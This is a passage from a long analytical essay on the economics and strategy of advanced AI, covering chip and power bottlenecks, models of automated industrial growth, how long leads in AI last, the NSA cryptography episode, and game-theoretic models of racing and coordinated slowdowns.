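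The 13% figure assumes an elasticity of 1 between the tasks people do and the tasks AI does. In the earlier table, output has no ceiling at that elasticity, so the assumption removes the bottlenecks that would make physical capacity scarce. With a lower elasticity, adding AI workers would achieve less and less, and growth would trail off unless AI kept taking over new tasks quickly enough. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that growth might take many decades to explode in an economy just above the threshold. The comparison between hardware and other sectors is probably more reliable than the dates.

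The model also isn't independent support for Forethought's odds. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives only qualitative reasons for those odds and refers readers to forthcoming mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, two of the economists who later built the model with Davidson.

### Prices and chip supply in 2026

Thinking is getting cheaper much faster than the equipment it requires, as we would expect if scarcity is moving to infrastructure. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the annual fall at five- to tenfold, and cites other estimates that range from about threefold to a thousandfold, depending on the test and the level of performance. The performance a dollar of AI chips buys has grown by only about 49% a year since 2023,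 according to Epoch AI. Cheaper hardware therefore accounts for a factor of about 1.5 in a 13-fold annual fall, and the remaining factor of nearly nine comes from better software, competition between AI companies and other causes.

Yet companies have kept buying more chips. By Epoch AI's figures, quarterly sales of AI chips rose from less than $4 billion at the start of 2023 to $39 billion in the last quarter of 2024 and about $60 billion a year later (all in 2025 dollars). Epoch AI also reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. At 2.5-fold a year, it would take about 28 years to use up the 11 orders of magnitude of growth that Forethought sees as possible in chip technology and production.

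Agents need fast memory and connections between chips as well as raw computing power, so computing power alone greatly understates the growth in the number of agents that companies can run. Epoch AI's *AI chips* takes these into account and gives a 4.6-fold increase in the capacity to run agents in one year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power. Better hardware is therefore making up for part of the shortage.

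Demand has nevertheless outrun supply. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls chip production a binding constraint on the growth of compute. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, OpenAI's spending on compute is growing about threefold a year, and Anthropic's is growing faster. Both are growing much faster than worldwide spending on chips, so these companies are taking a growing share of the supply, which they can't keep doing for many years.

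The shortage was worst in a few parts of the supply chain. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and over 90% of its high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor wafers. The demand for memory also raised the prices that makers of phones, cars and games consoles paid for it, much as one would expect from the worked example when the supply of an input cannot expand quickly.

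Some shortages ease fairly fast. Analysts' estimates that Epoch AI collected imply that TSMC's packaging capacity grew from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025. The owner of a bottleneck can charge high prices only until rivals or customers build a way around it. So packaging is a weaker long-term advantage than a leading chip factory, and a chip factory is a weaker one than ASML's printing machines, which no other company makes.

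Chip designers have captured some of the income from the shortage. Google's v6e chips offer about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300. Much of the difference is probably because Google gets its own chips at close to the cost of making them, while Nvidia's customers also pay its large profit margin. An AI company that designs its own chips can keep that margin, though it still has to compete for TSMC's capacity.

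### Data centres, power and local votes

The chips also need data centres to run in. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was equivalent to about 80,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. By June 2025 it had reached the equivalent of about 300,000. The largest is now SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Because the largest sites are growing faster than chip sales, a few companies can concentrate more and more computing power in one place, which makes it easier for them to train very large models.

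Electricity is harder to economise on than chips. An AI chip uses about 1,000 watts at full load, and by late 2025 AI data centres had a total capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's peak demand. Chips do roughly 30% to 40% more work per watt each year, but their total computing power grows much faster, so each year's new chips need nearly twice as much electricity as the previous year's. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI systems, now compares hardware by the number of agents it can run per megawatt, which matters more than the price of a chip to a company with a limited grid connection.

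Epoch AI observes that chips without power sit in warehouses. A company that already has a site with a power connection therefore has an advantage over a richer rival that is still looking for one. Money could also become a limit. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The companies would then need to borrow, draw on savings or slow their spending.

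Data centre builders also need permission. On November 3, 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) lists higher utility bills, water use and air pollution among the opponents' reasons.

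If a town votes against a data centre, the company can usually build it elsewhere in the country. But finding another site takes time, and a year's delay is serious when the size of the largest data centre more than triples in that period. AI can design a better cooling system or draft a planning application, but it can't make residents accept a higher electricity bill. Companies might have to pay for new power plants themselves or share more of the profits with the towns that host their data centres. If opposition keeps spreading, sites that already have approval will become more valuable, even if their owners have weaker AI.

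### Who is earning the income

Prices and shortages show that infrastructure is scarce, but the worked example also implies that thinking will earn a smaller share of income. Compute already made up 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies that publish a breakdown, according to a January 2026 analysis by Epoch AI. That is below the 91% in the example, and part of the spending pays for the chip designers' own research.

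AI companies' revenue has grown enormously, and it can grow even while total spending on thinking falls, as it does by two-thirds in the example. AI still does a small part of the world's cognitive work, so the companies selling it can earn more each year by taking over work that people used to do. To test the prediction, economists would have to add together what people and AI companies earn from cognitive work and see whether the total falls relative to income from equipment, land and energy. With so little of the work automated, it would be surprising if they could already see a fall.

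The shift has therefore begun in the production of AI, where chips and power now limit how fast companies can grow, but the wider economy shows little sign of it. It may appear next in science. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that by the end of the decade the physical parts of research will have advanced proportionally less than the digital parts, and notes that this would give companies a strong incentive to speed up the physical work. If AI companies' profit margins then shrank while laboratories, chipmakers and power suppliers kept theirs, Khosravirad's claim would look right. If AI companies kept high margins even with several close competitors, thinking would probably be a better substitute for equipment than he assumes.

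## How fast automated industry could grow

Chips, power plants and factories are scarce partly because people have to build them, and the workforce grows slowly. If robots could build them, the owners of infrastructure would keep their advantage only until a rival's robots had built as much. Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about every year, compared with every few decades now. Building up to that from today's economy would be slower, which greatly affects how much a head start is worth.

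### What the calculation measures

Binder assumes that AI and robots can do all the work in industry. He assumes no other new technology, so every industry keeps the methods it used in 2017, the year of the latest detailed US data.

Those data are input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. The entries for aluminium smelting, for example, show how much electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry holds. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

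The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest growth that such an economy can sustain. In a simple example with a single product, each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and wears out 5 cents of equipment, leaving 45 cents. Producing that dollar every year also takes 75 cents' worth of plant. If robots do all the work and nobody consumes anything, the whole 45 cents can go into new plant. Capacity then grows at a rate of 45/75, or 60% a year, and output doubles in about 14 months.

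With many industries, the condition becomes

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

where *x* lists the output of every industry and *g* is the growth rate. Per dollar of output, *A* gives the materials each industry uses up, *D* the equipment it has to replace, and *B* the plant it needs. Most mixes of industries can't keep growing evenly, because some product such as steel runs short and holds up the rest. Von Neumann's method finds the mix in which every industry grows at the same rate and that rate is as high as possible.

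The US tables cover 402 industries. Binder's longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses 398 sectors plus two for robots and computing. In the fastest-growing mix, construction rises from about 5% of output to nearly 20%, and machinery from 1% to 17%. This economy makes hardly any consumer goods. It grows so much faster than today's because it can use everything it builds. Today, extra factories would stand empty for lack of workers, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

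The table shows how the doubling time changes as Binder adds more realistic assumptions, each on top of the last.

| Assumption added | Doubling time at present working hours | Doubling time if plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing have a price | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
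| Equipment takes a month to install, and buildings tie up capital for six months | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Consumption affects the doubling time most, so doubling "about every year" describes an economy that reinvests nearly everything, as a country might in wartime. Binder thinks competition would push countries and companies to reinvest more. The result doesn't depend much on American data. Coarser tables for 18 rich countries give an average doubling time of 1.3 years, leaving out Ireland and Britain, whose figures are unreliable.

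### A robot that pays for itself in six weeks

Binder also uses a simple calculation to show why investors would rush to invest in robots. If a robot costs $30,000 and replaces a worker who earns $30 an hour, it pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of working around the clock. In a year it would do more than $260,000 worth of work.

However, the number of robots could not double every six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar make a similar calculation in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), with a $100,000 robot that pays for itself in five months. They point out that the robot's price covers only a small part of the factory's cost, because the maker spreads that cost over many years of production. Doubling the number of robots quickly means building new factories and paying for them almost at once. This raises the doubling time from five months to between one and two years,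 though cheaper AI labour in the factories might bring it back to about one year. The calculation also assumes that wages stay at $30 an hour, but millions of robots competing for the same work would lower them.

In Binder's model, robots are a small part of the economy, so their price has a limited effect on growth. He writes that making robots and chips ten times as expensive would not affect growth significantly. But in the longer series, that increase raises the doubling time at present working hours from 1.2 years to 2.1, which is significant if two countries are racing.

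Computing is the more uncertain cost. Binder relies on an estimate that matching a human brain takes about 10¹⁵ operations a second, though plausible estimates span four orders of magnitude. At 10¹⁵, one $425,000 server could replace more than a hundred workers. In a reply to a reader, he accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth substantially, but he expects that they would soon fall.

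### Getting there from today's economy

Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for rapid growth. It produces plenty of food, entertainment and health care but few machine tools and almost no autonomous robots. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates the fastest way to shift to a mix suited to rapid growth without reducing anyone's consumption.

Production of machinery and metals doubles within months, because rapid growth requires far more of them than the country makes now. Energy takes the longest to double because it is already a large industry and new power plants require a lot of capital. Since every industry needs energy, Binder uses the output of utilities as the best single measure of the size of the economy.

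| Output of utilities | At present working hours | If plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Four times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| Eight times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

These figures assume that new plants start producing as soon as someone pays for them. Realistic construction delays lengthen the 2.4 years to about four. In Binder's article, electricity generation therefore doubles in about four years and again in another two, while total production takes several years to double. Physical goods would become more expensive at first, because investors would bid against one another for machinery and builders. Factories might even hire more people for a while.

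The size of the initial investment has surprisingly little effect on how soon output doubles. In a simplified version of the model, output doubles in about five years if investors put 13% of national income into automated production, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1%. The automated sector doubles roughly once a year, so it needs about seven more years to make up for starting 130 times smaller. That would still be a very long delay for a country in a race.

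### Three stages of growth

The industrial explosion is the rapid growth of output once robots and factories can build more of themselves. Davidson and Hadshar divide it into three stages and, unlike Binder, include improvements in technology. The chip production loop is one part of the industrial explosion.

In the first stage, workers wear cameras and microphones while AI tells them what to do next and reorganises the factories around them. Davidson and Hadshar think this could make workers twice as productive and firms three times as productive. Office workers who had lost their jobs to AI could double the number of manual workers. Together, these changes could produce a one-time increase in output of about tenfold.

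Ten seems too high, because the best firms often have better machines as well as better managers, and a second worker adds little at a machine that already runs all day. The battery company in the earlier example could not even double its output by thinking harder unless that also made its equipment more productive.

In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would at first double about once a year, whereas the latest doubling took six years. One of their two methods compares the annual output of US manufacturing with the value of its factories and equipment. They credit that method to Binder and a colleague, so their agreement with Binder is only partly independent.

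Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Across the economy, costs have halved with about every three doublings of production. If robots followed that pattern, each doubling would take about 79% as long as the one before. Ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase, would take 4.4 years instead of ten.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build things almost atom by atom. Small things can copy themselves quickly. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Forethought suggests that doubling times of days or weeks may eventually be possible. Animals show that physics allows replication at this speed, but that is weak evidence that engineers could build machines to do it.

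Davidson and Hadshar expect all this to begin after AI has taken over AI research, because physical tasks are more varied and there is far less data on how people do them. Industry would also grow more slowly at first. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI model as soon as it is trained, but it would need years to build millions of robots. The winner of the AI-research race might therefore have excellent robot designs long before it could use them at scale.

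### What a head start is worth

If industrial output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start will produce four times as much as a rival that began at the same size. Binder points this out because military power depends on industry. If robots work in the factories and weapons need fewer soldiers, a country with a small population could outproduce a much larger one.

But suppose the rival starts with three times the leader's industrial base. If the rival doesn't grow while the leader doubles every year, the leader needs about 1.6 years of its two-year head start to catch up, since 2^1.6 is about 3. When the rival starts to automate at the end of the second year, the leader has four units of output and the rival has three. If both then double every year, the leader stays only a third larger.

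The slow build-out makes the head start even less useful, because growth is slowest in the years when the leader is growing alone. In Binder's model, energy output cannot double within two years, even if the country reinvests everything it can. The leader would therefore have less than two units when the rival began with three. If the rival then followed the same path two years behind, Binder's figures for plants running day and night imply that the leader would draw level after about four and a half years. At present working hours, the leader would never catch up, because a two-year lead would eventually multiply its output by only about 2.9, and the rival starts with three times as much.

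Willingness to save could matter as much as an early start. If two equal countries could each grow at 80% a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the second's output after two years. A lead also matters less if both countries consume more. When each reinvests half its output, output doubles every 20 months, and a country with a two-year lead has 2.3 times the other's output instead of four times.

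In all these calculations, growth settles at a constant rate, so the ratio between the two countries stops changing. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers growth that accelerates as an economy gets bigger, in which case the larger economy pulls further ahead. That economy might belong to the country with more factories, even if its AI is worse. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to AGI and still dominate industry.

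Binder models a closed economy that makes everything it needs, but no country today could make advanced chips alone. Even if the United States led in AI, most of the world's factories and manual workers would still be elsewhere. American AI companies would have good reason to sell their services to German manufacturers, for example, and the resulting robots would be in Germany. Forethought therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, unless the government blocks such sales. To outgrow everyone else, a country would probably need more than half of world output, alone or with its trading partners.

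### Materials, adoption and regulation

Raw materials would slow growth but probably not stop it. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and machines would mean mining about as much again, from poorer ore. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that copper mines would need 1.4 times as much capital per tonne in an economy twice today's size, and 3.3 times as much in one ten times today's size. But aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, and mining is only about 1% of US output.

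Oil is a harder limit. About 1,500 billion barrels remain, and building an economy five times as large would take at least 2,500 billion, so the economy would have to run on electricity well before it reached that size. With plants running day and night, the doubling time would rise from 0.9 years to about 1.4 with nuclear power, or 1.5 with solar panels and batteries, at the costs Binder projects for 2030. These figures don't include construction delays.

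Firms may also take years to adopt the technology. Binder replies that this would only delay the explosion. He calls a few years of delay "a rounding error" because nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable in a long-range forecast, but in a race where the leader is two years ahead, a three-year delay in one country could decide the outcome.

His argument about regulation depends on competition. If one US state bans the robots, the factories will go to another, and if the United States bans them, China will soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from building the robots, and "someone would say yes". This makes a permanent worldwide ban look unlikely. But the country that says yes may not be the one with the best AI, since American voters have already been turning down data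 centres.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviewed nine counterarguments and concluded that explosive growth is plausible, but that high confidence in it is unwarranted. It left open how strictly governments would regulate and how far physical bottlenecks would slow production. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thinks Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is. That seems fair, since Binder's model assumes full automation.

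### Hands, repairs and unwritten knowledge

Much of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee is about robots. Cotra thinks humanoid robots are not very useful yet mainly because the AI controlling them isn't good enough. Binder agrees, and notes that people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so machines could do skilled work long before computers could guide them. Lee thinks their bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has a great many touch sensors, and picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force.

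Recent results give each side some support. Figure, a Californian robot maker, tested its robots on whole household tasks, such as making a bed, in 30 homes they had never been in. The robots succeeded in 56% of trials, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026), compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. Better training made a large difference, as Cotra would expect, but the robots still failed almost half the time.

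Robot hands are improving more slowly than demonstrations suggest. At a robot competition in Beijing in August 2026, the winning pair fastened 18 screws in just under five minutes, or about one every 16 seconds, according to People's Daily's *Getting a grip* (2026). Soft materials are harder to handle. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that separating two pieces of fabric is difficult for a humanoid robot because too much force distorts the cloth and too little fails to grip it.

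Lee worries at least as much about durability. He imagines a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out. By Binder's arithmetic, if a $30,000 robot lasted only one week, its work would cost about $179 an hour, six times the worker's wage. Lee also points to Starship's delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels that six years earlier seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot, but the robots are still uncommon, perhaps because of maintenance costs.

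Production is starting from a very low level. Companies shipped more than 38,000 humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026, according to a Counterpoint Research estimate reported in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Most of the recent growth came from theme parks, shops and other public places. If sales reached 50,000 this year and doubled every year, cumulative sales would pass 20 million in the ninth year. Binder's model reaches 20 million in about four years because it assumes that robots can already do any job and that investors move machinery and materials into building them.

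Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a humanoid prototype with all the abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. In Binder's model, there are hundreds of millions of robots after eight years. The two disagree more about when production could begin than about how fast it could grow.

Unwritten knowledge is another kind of obstacle. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. An input-output table records what a chip factory buys, but not what its engineers know. Binder doubts that chips would be a bottleneck, since making them takes only a small share of the economy's capital. But every robot needs chips, and even a cheap part can stop production if nobody can make it. Cotra expects AI to learn the engineers' skills,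 which is plausible if its developers have access to the factories. A country that led in AI but had few chip factories would have fewer workers to learn from.

Some tasks may stay hard to automate for a long time. Binder replies that people would move to whatever AI could not do, much as Eth and Davidson argue about research. If AI could not do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. This assumes that people can learn the work and are in the right place. Lee gives the example of a mine in Chile, where someone has to be on site for the 1% of the work that the robots can't do. He thinks even a society run by AI would need tens of millions of people for such jobs.

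This objection is strong against Cotra's forecast of AI that can survive without people, but much weaker against rapid industrial growth. A large country already has tens of millions of workers. Lee himself expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of many jobs and hire people for the rest. If they did this throughout industry, the same workforce could support 20 to 100 times as much output, as long as supplies of machines, materials and energy kept up.

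## How long a lead lasts and what slowing down costs

Leads in AI are short, usually a few months, because a company that falls behind can copy the leader, hire its staff or download a model that someone else has released for free. But if AI research accelerates, a few months could contain several years of progress at today's pace, which could make even a short lead very valuable.

### Leads in time and in capability

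Suppose company A reaches every level of ability four months before company B. If automated research makes both companies ten times as fast, B still reaches each level four months after A, but A now makes as much progress in four months as it would in 40 at today's pace. The capability gap widens during the period when A has accelerated and B has not. For comparison, GPT-4 was the best public model 40 months before December 2026.

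The gap narrows again if progress slows. As AI approached some limit, each month would bring less improvement, so B would end up with nearly the same abilities as A. A would therefore have to use its advantage while progress was still fast.

If B also has less compute, its lag in months grows too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the leader takes 18 months to get through this period at full speed. A company's research pace grows with the square root of its research compute, so four times the compute doubles the pace. By Gan's equations, a company with half the leader's research compute would need 22.1 months, and one with a quarter would need 26.6. Even if both started level with the leader, they would finish about four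 and nine months later.

When the leader finishes, the company with half the compute is only about three and a half months behind, but it has covered just 44% of the distance on Gan's capability scale. The capability gap is this large because AI makes research ten times as productive by the end of the period. The scale and the inputs are assumptions, so the 44% is only an illustration.

### How rivals catch up

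A rival can keep up with the leader by reading papers, hiring staff, training on the leader's outputs (distillation) or starting from an open model. If copying the leader and training a new model takes four months, it will probably still take nearly that long after the leader accelerates, and the rival will be further behind in capability when it finishes. A rival also can't distil a model that the leader uses only internally. Acceleration would therefore weaken some of the main ways followers have kept up so far.

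Stealing the leader's model closes the gap at once, but the thief still needs chips to keep up. If it has a quarter of the leader's research compute and so progresses half as fast, it loses half a month every month and is four months behind again after eight months. Theft would matter most just before AI progress accelerates, when the thief could start its own feedback loop from the same point as the leader.

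### Measured gaps

The best public data on how long a lead lasts compare closed models, which companies run on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that since January the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi, scored 158.2.

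| What the test measures | Date | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall capability, Epoch AI's index | October 2025 | 3 months (7 points) |
| Overall capability, Epoch AI's index | January to May 2026 | 4 months (8 points) |
| Overall capability, Artificial Analysis's index | June 2026 | 3.4 months at equal capability |
| Visual and spatial reasoning | September 2026 | About 7 months |
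| Cybersecurity | 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the gap between open and closed models has widened slightly since October 2025. The longer gaps in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* come from narrower tests, so they don't show that the overall gap has kept growing. The gap has been longer in the past. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4.

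The size of the lead in June depends heavily on how it is measured. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) found that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag does not measure how far the frontier had moved in that time.

Leading closed companies are also close to one another. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that the American ones are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

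Researchers calculate these gaps from release dates, but companies use new models internally first. If the leader keeps a model to itself for five months while its follower releases immediately, a real gap of nine months appears as four. The public gap can shrink while the real one grows. Anthropic has paused some launches, and if open developers keep releasing models in the meantime, the charts will show them catching up even if they aren't. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its research without anyone outside noticing. To measure the real gap, outsiders would need to know when each company first used a model internally, which few companies report.

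### What first place is worth

In the race to automate AI research, rivals could be unable to catch up if the software feedback loop accelerates and they can't get access to the leader's internal models. The leader's advantage could then be much more than commercial. Chan and colleagues argue that the checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while no one can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. A state might turn a small advantage in cyber operations into a decisive one, or a company with secret access to the best models might use them to persuade key officials. Rivals who fear this might strike first, so a lead that looks decisive could put the leader in danger.

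Chan and colleagues acknowledge that all this is uncertain. AI might become superhuman in a few fields long before it does so generally, and new technology would still take time to build. If acceleration fades, the leader has a better model for a few months, much as today.

In the AGI race, a few months of cheap cognitive labour that rivals lacked would let the leader make a lot of money and start many projects, but probably not build an industrial lead. The leader would stay ahead only if it used those months to gain control of something rivals couldn't copy, such as chip supply, or to stop them from developing AGI at all.

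In a race to automate research in a particular field, the first to reach a result, such as a proof, can hold that place permanently but gain little advantage in reaching the next result. A company that finds one drug has only a modest advantage in finding another, and rivals can rent similar models to look for it.

### The cryptography findings

Cryptography is an unusual field to race in because a discovery may be worth most to someone who keeps it secret. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement* that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they said there was no immediate threat to the public.

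The New York Times's sources say that, weeks before the announcement, the US National Security Agency (NSA) asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compares the situation to a secret regulatory regime. The NSA has since disputed that it is slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

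The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objects to slowing such research. Her *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) argues for careful disclosure, but says nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The companies' announcement supports her. The two rivals may not have found the same weaknesses, but they made similar discoveries at about the same time, so a third company could be close behind.

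Her argument is strongest when defenders need a long time to respond. Suppose replacing a weak code across the internet takes three years, and a hostile state finds the weakness after one. The state then has two years to exploit it. A pause at two American companies would not delay that state, and could delay the warning that gets everyone else to start replacing the code. Attack and defence are also hard to separate. The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) notes that three of the four cryptography papers Anthropic published in November supported the security of newer codes.

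A pause could still give defenders time. If the two companies' internal models are well ahead of everyone else's, others may need many months to repeat the discoveries. But this is a better argument for keeping methods secret than for stopping the research. Pausing a domain race on its own would also be hard, because the discoveries came from general models, and anyone with access to a similar model can look for the same weaknesses. The companies say they are adding safeguards against such use, but these don't cover rivals' models.

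### Why racing discourages caution

Economists and philosophers began studying this problem well before there was much of a race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is how fast it could go without precautions, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of capability minus *s* wins. The probability of disaster is then 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level.

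*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) emphasises that a disaster in the model leaves every team with nothing. Without a disaster, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the runner-up lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. It could instead win by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − *d*, which is also roughly what it could then expect to get. It will do this whenever *es* is larger than *d*, so the most safety the leader can afford is

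*s* = *d*/*e*

With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5 with the same lead, the chance of disaster falls to 60%. A lead as large as the enmity level lets the leader be completely safe.

In *Racing to the precipice*, the danger increases with more teams and, surprisingly, with better information about rivals. One reason is that a team that knows its lead is narrow also knows it can take few precautions without losing that lead. Laboratory behaviour is consistent with the idea that competition reduces caution. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind, and their choices also depended on what their opponent had just done. The experiment used a simple game, so it is only weak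 evidence about companies with boards, regulators and reputations.

More recent work considers whether rivals could agree to slow down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the view, held by supporters of racing, that rivals face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. One reason it gives is that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too. If a disaster would do more harm than winning would do good, each side would prefer to stop provided the other did. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could then lead countries to a moratorium.

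When asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines enforcement using a model in which two companies can each stop for good, and each would rather stop if the other will. The outcome depends on trust, meaning how likely each company thinks it is that the other is rational and would respond to a stop. With little trust, both race until there is a disaster. With moderate trust, they might stop at once or race to disaster. With a lot of trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever.

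Faster detection sometimes makes companies less likely to stop. If a company can quickly see whether its rival has stopped, it may prefer to wait and stop second, and if both wait, neither stops. This problem disappears once detection is fast enough, because a company that stops can expect its rival to respond quickly. In *Import AI 468*, Clark concludes that a slowdown would need both trust and ways to verify what companies report, as nuclear arms control did. Such verification is compatible with the 2013 finding that information is dangerous, since a company can learn whether its rival has kept a promise without learning exactly how far ahead the rival is.

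*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can slow down and speed up again. Danger arises when AI gets ahead of safety research, which advances at a steady rate. If the danger to profits is small, both companies race. If it is large, restraint is in each company's own interest. In between, either racing or restraint can persist, depending on what the companies expect of each other.

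Faster safety research lowers these thresholds and makes it easier for companies to cooperate, because they give up less profit by slowing to a safe pace. Let *α* measure how strongly a company's own progress raises its profits, *β* how strongly its rival's progress lowers them, and *g* the speed of safety research as a share of the fastest possible AI progress. Mutual restraint becomes possible when the danger reaches (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), and all-out racing stops making sense when the danger passes (1 − *g*)*α*. If *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the first threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 and the second from 1 to 0.2.

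Secret internal AI models make cooperation harder, because a company that breaks its promise can build a larger lead before anyone notices. The analysis counts only the companies' lost profits, so a danger that fell mostly on the public could be enormous and still leave both companies racing, unless they cared about it for other reasons.

Gan tries to estimate how much racing adds to the risk of catastrophe. In the baseline, three racing companies get through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. A common limit on how much compute each company spends on capability research would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%. Requiring every company to spend a quarter of its compute on safety, without limiting its speed, would only cut it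 to 53.6%. These results illustrate how much a common rule could matter if the scenario were right, but they aren't evidence that it is.

Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if each published its findings immediately, because no one could get ahead. This finding and the 2013 model, in which a large lead allows a company to be cautious, can both be right. A company can relax if its rivals are too far behind to win, or if sharing makes it impossible for anyone to win. The dangerous case is a close race in which a secret discovery could still decide the outcome, and the leading American companies are currently quite close to that situation.

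### Slowing AI research and not other research

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "pace" automated AI development. They argued that companies were close to fully automating AI research and that this would bring serious risks. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, examined their case in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* The report found evidence that automation is advancing quickly, but much less evidence of how far AI progress would accelerate or how dangerous that would be.

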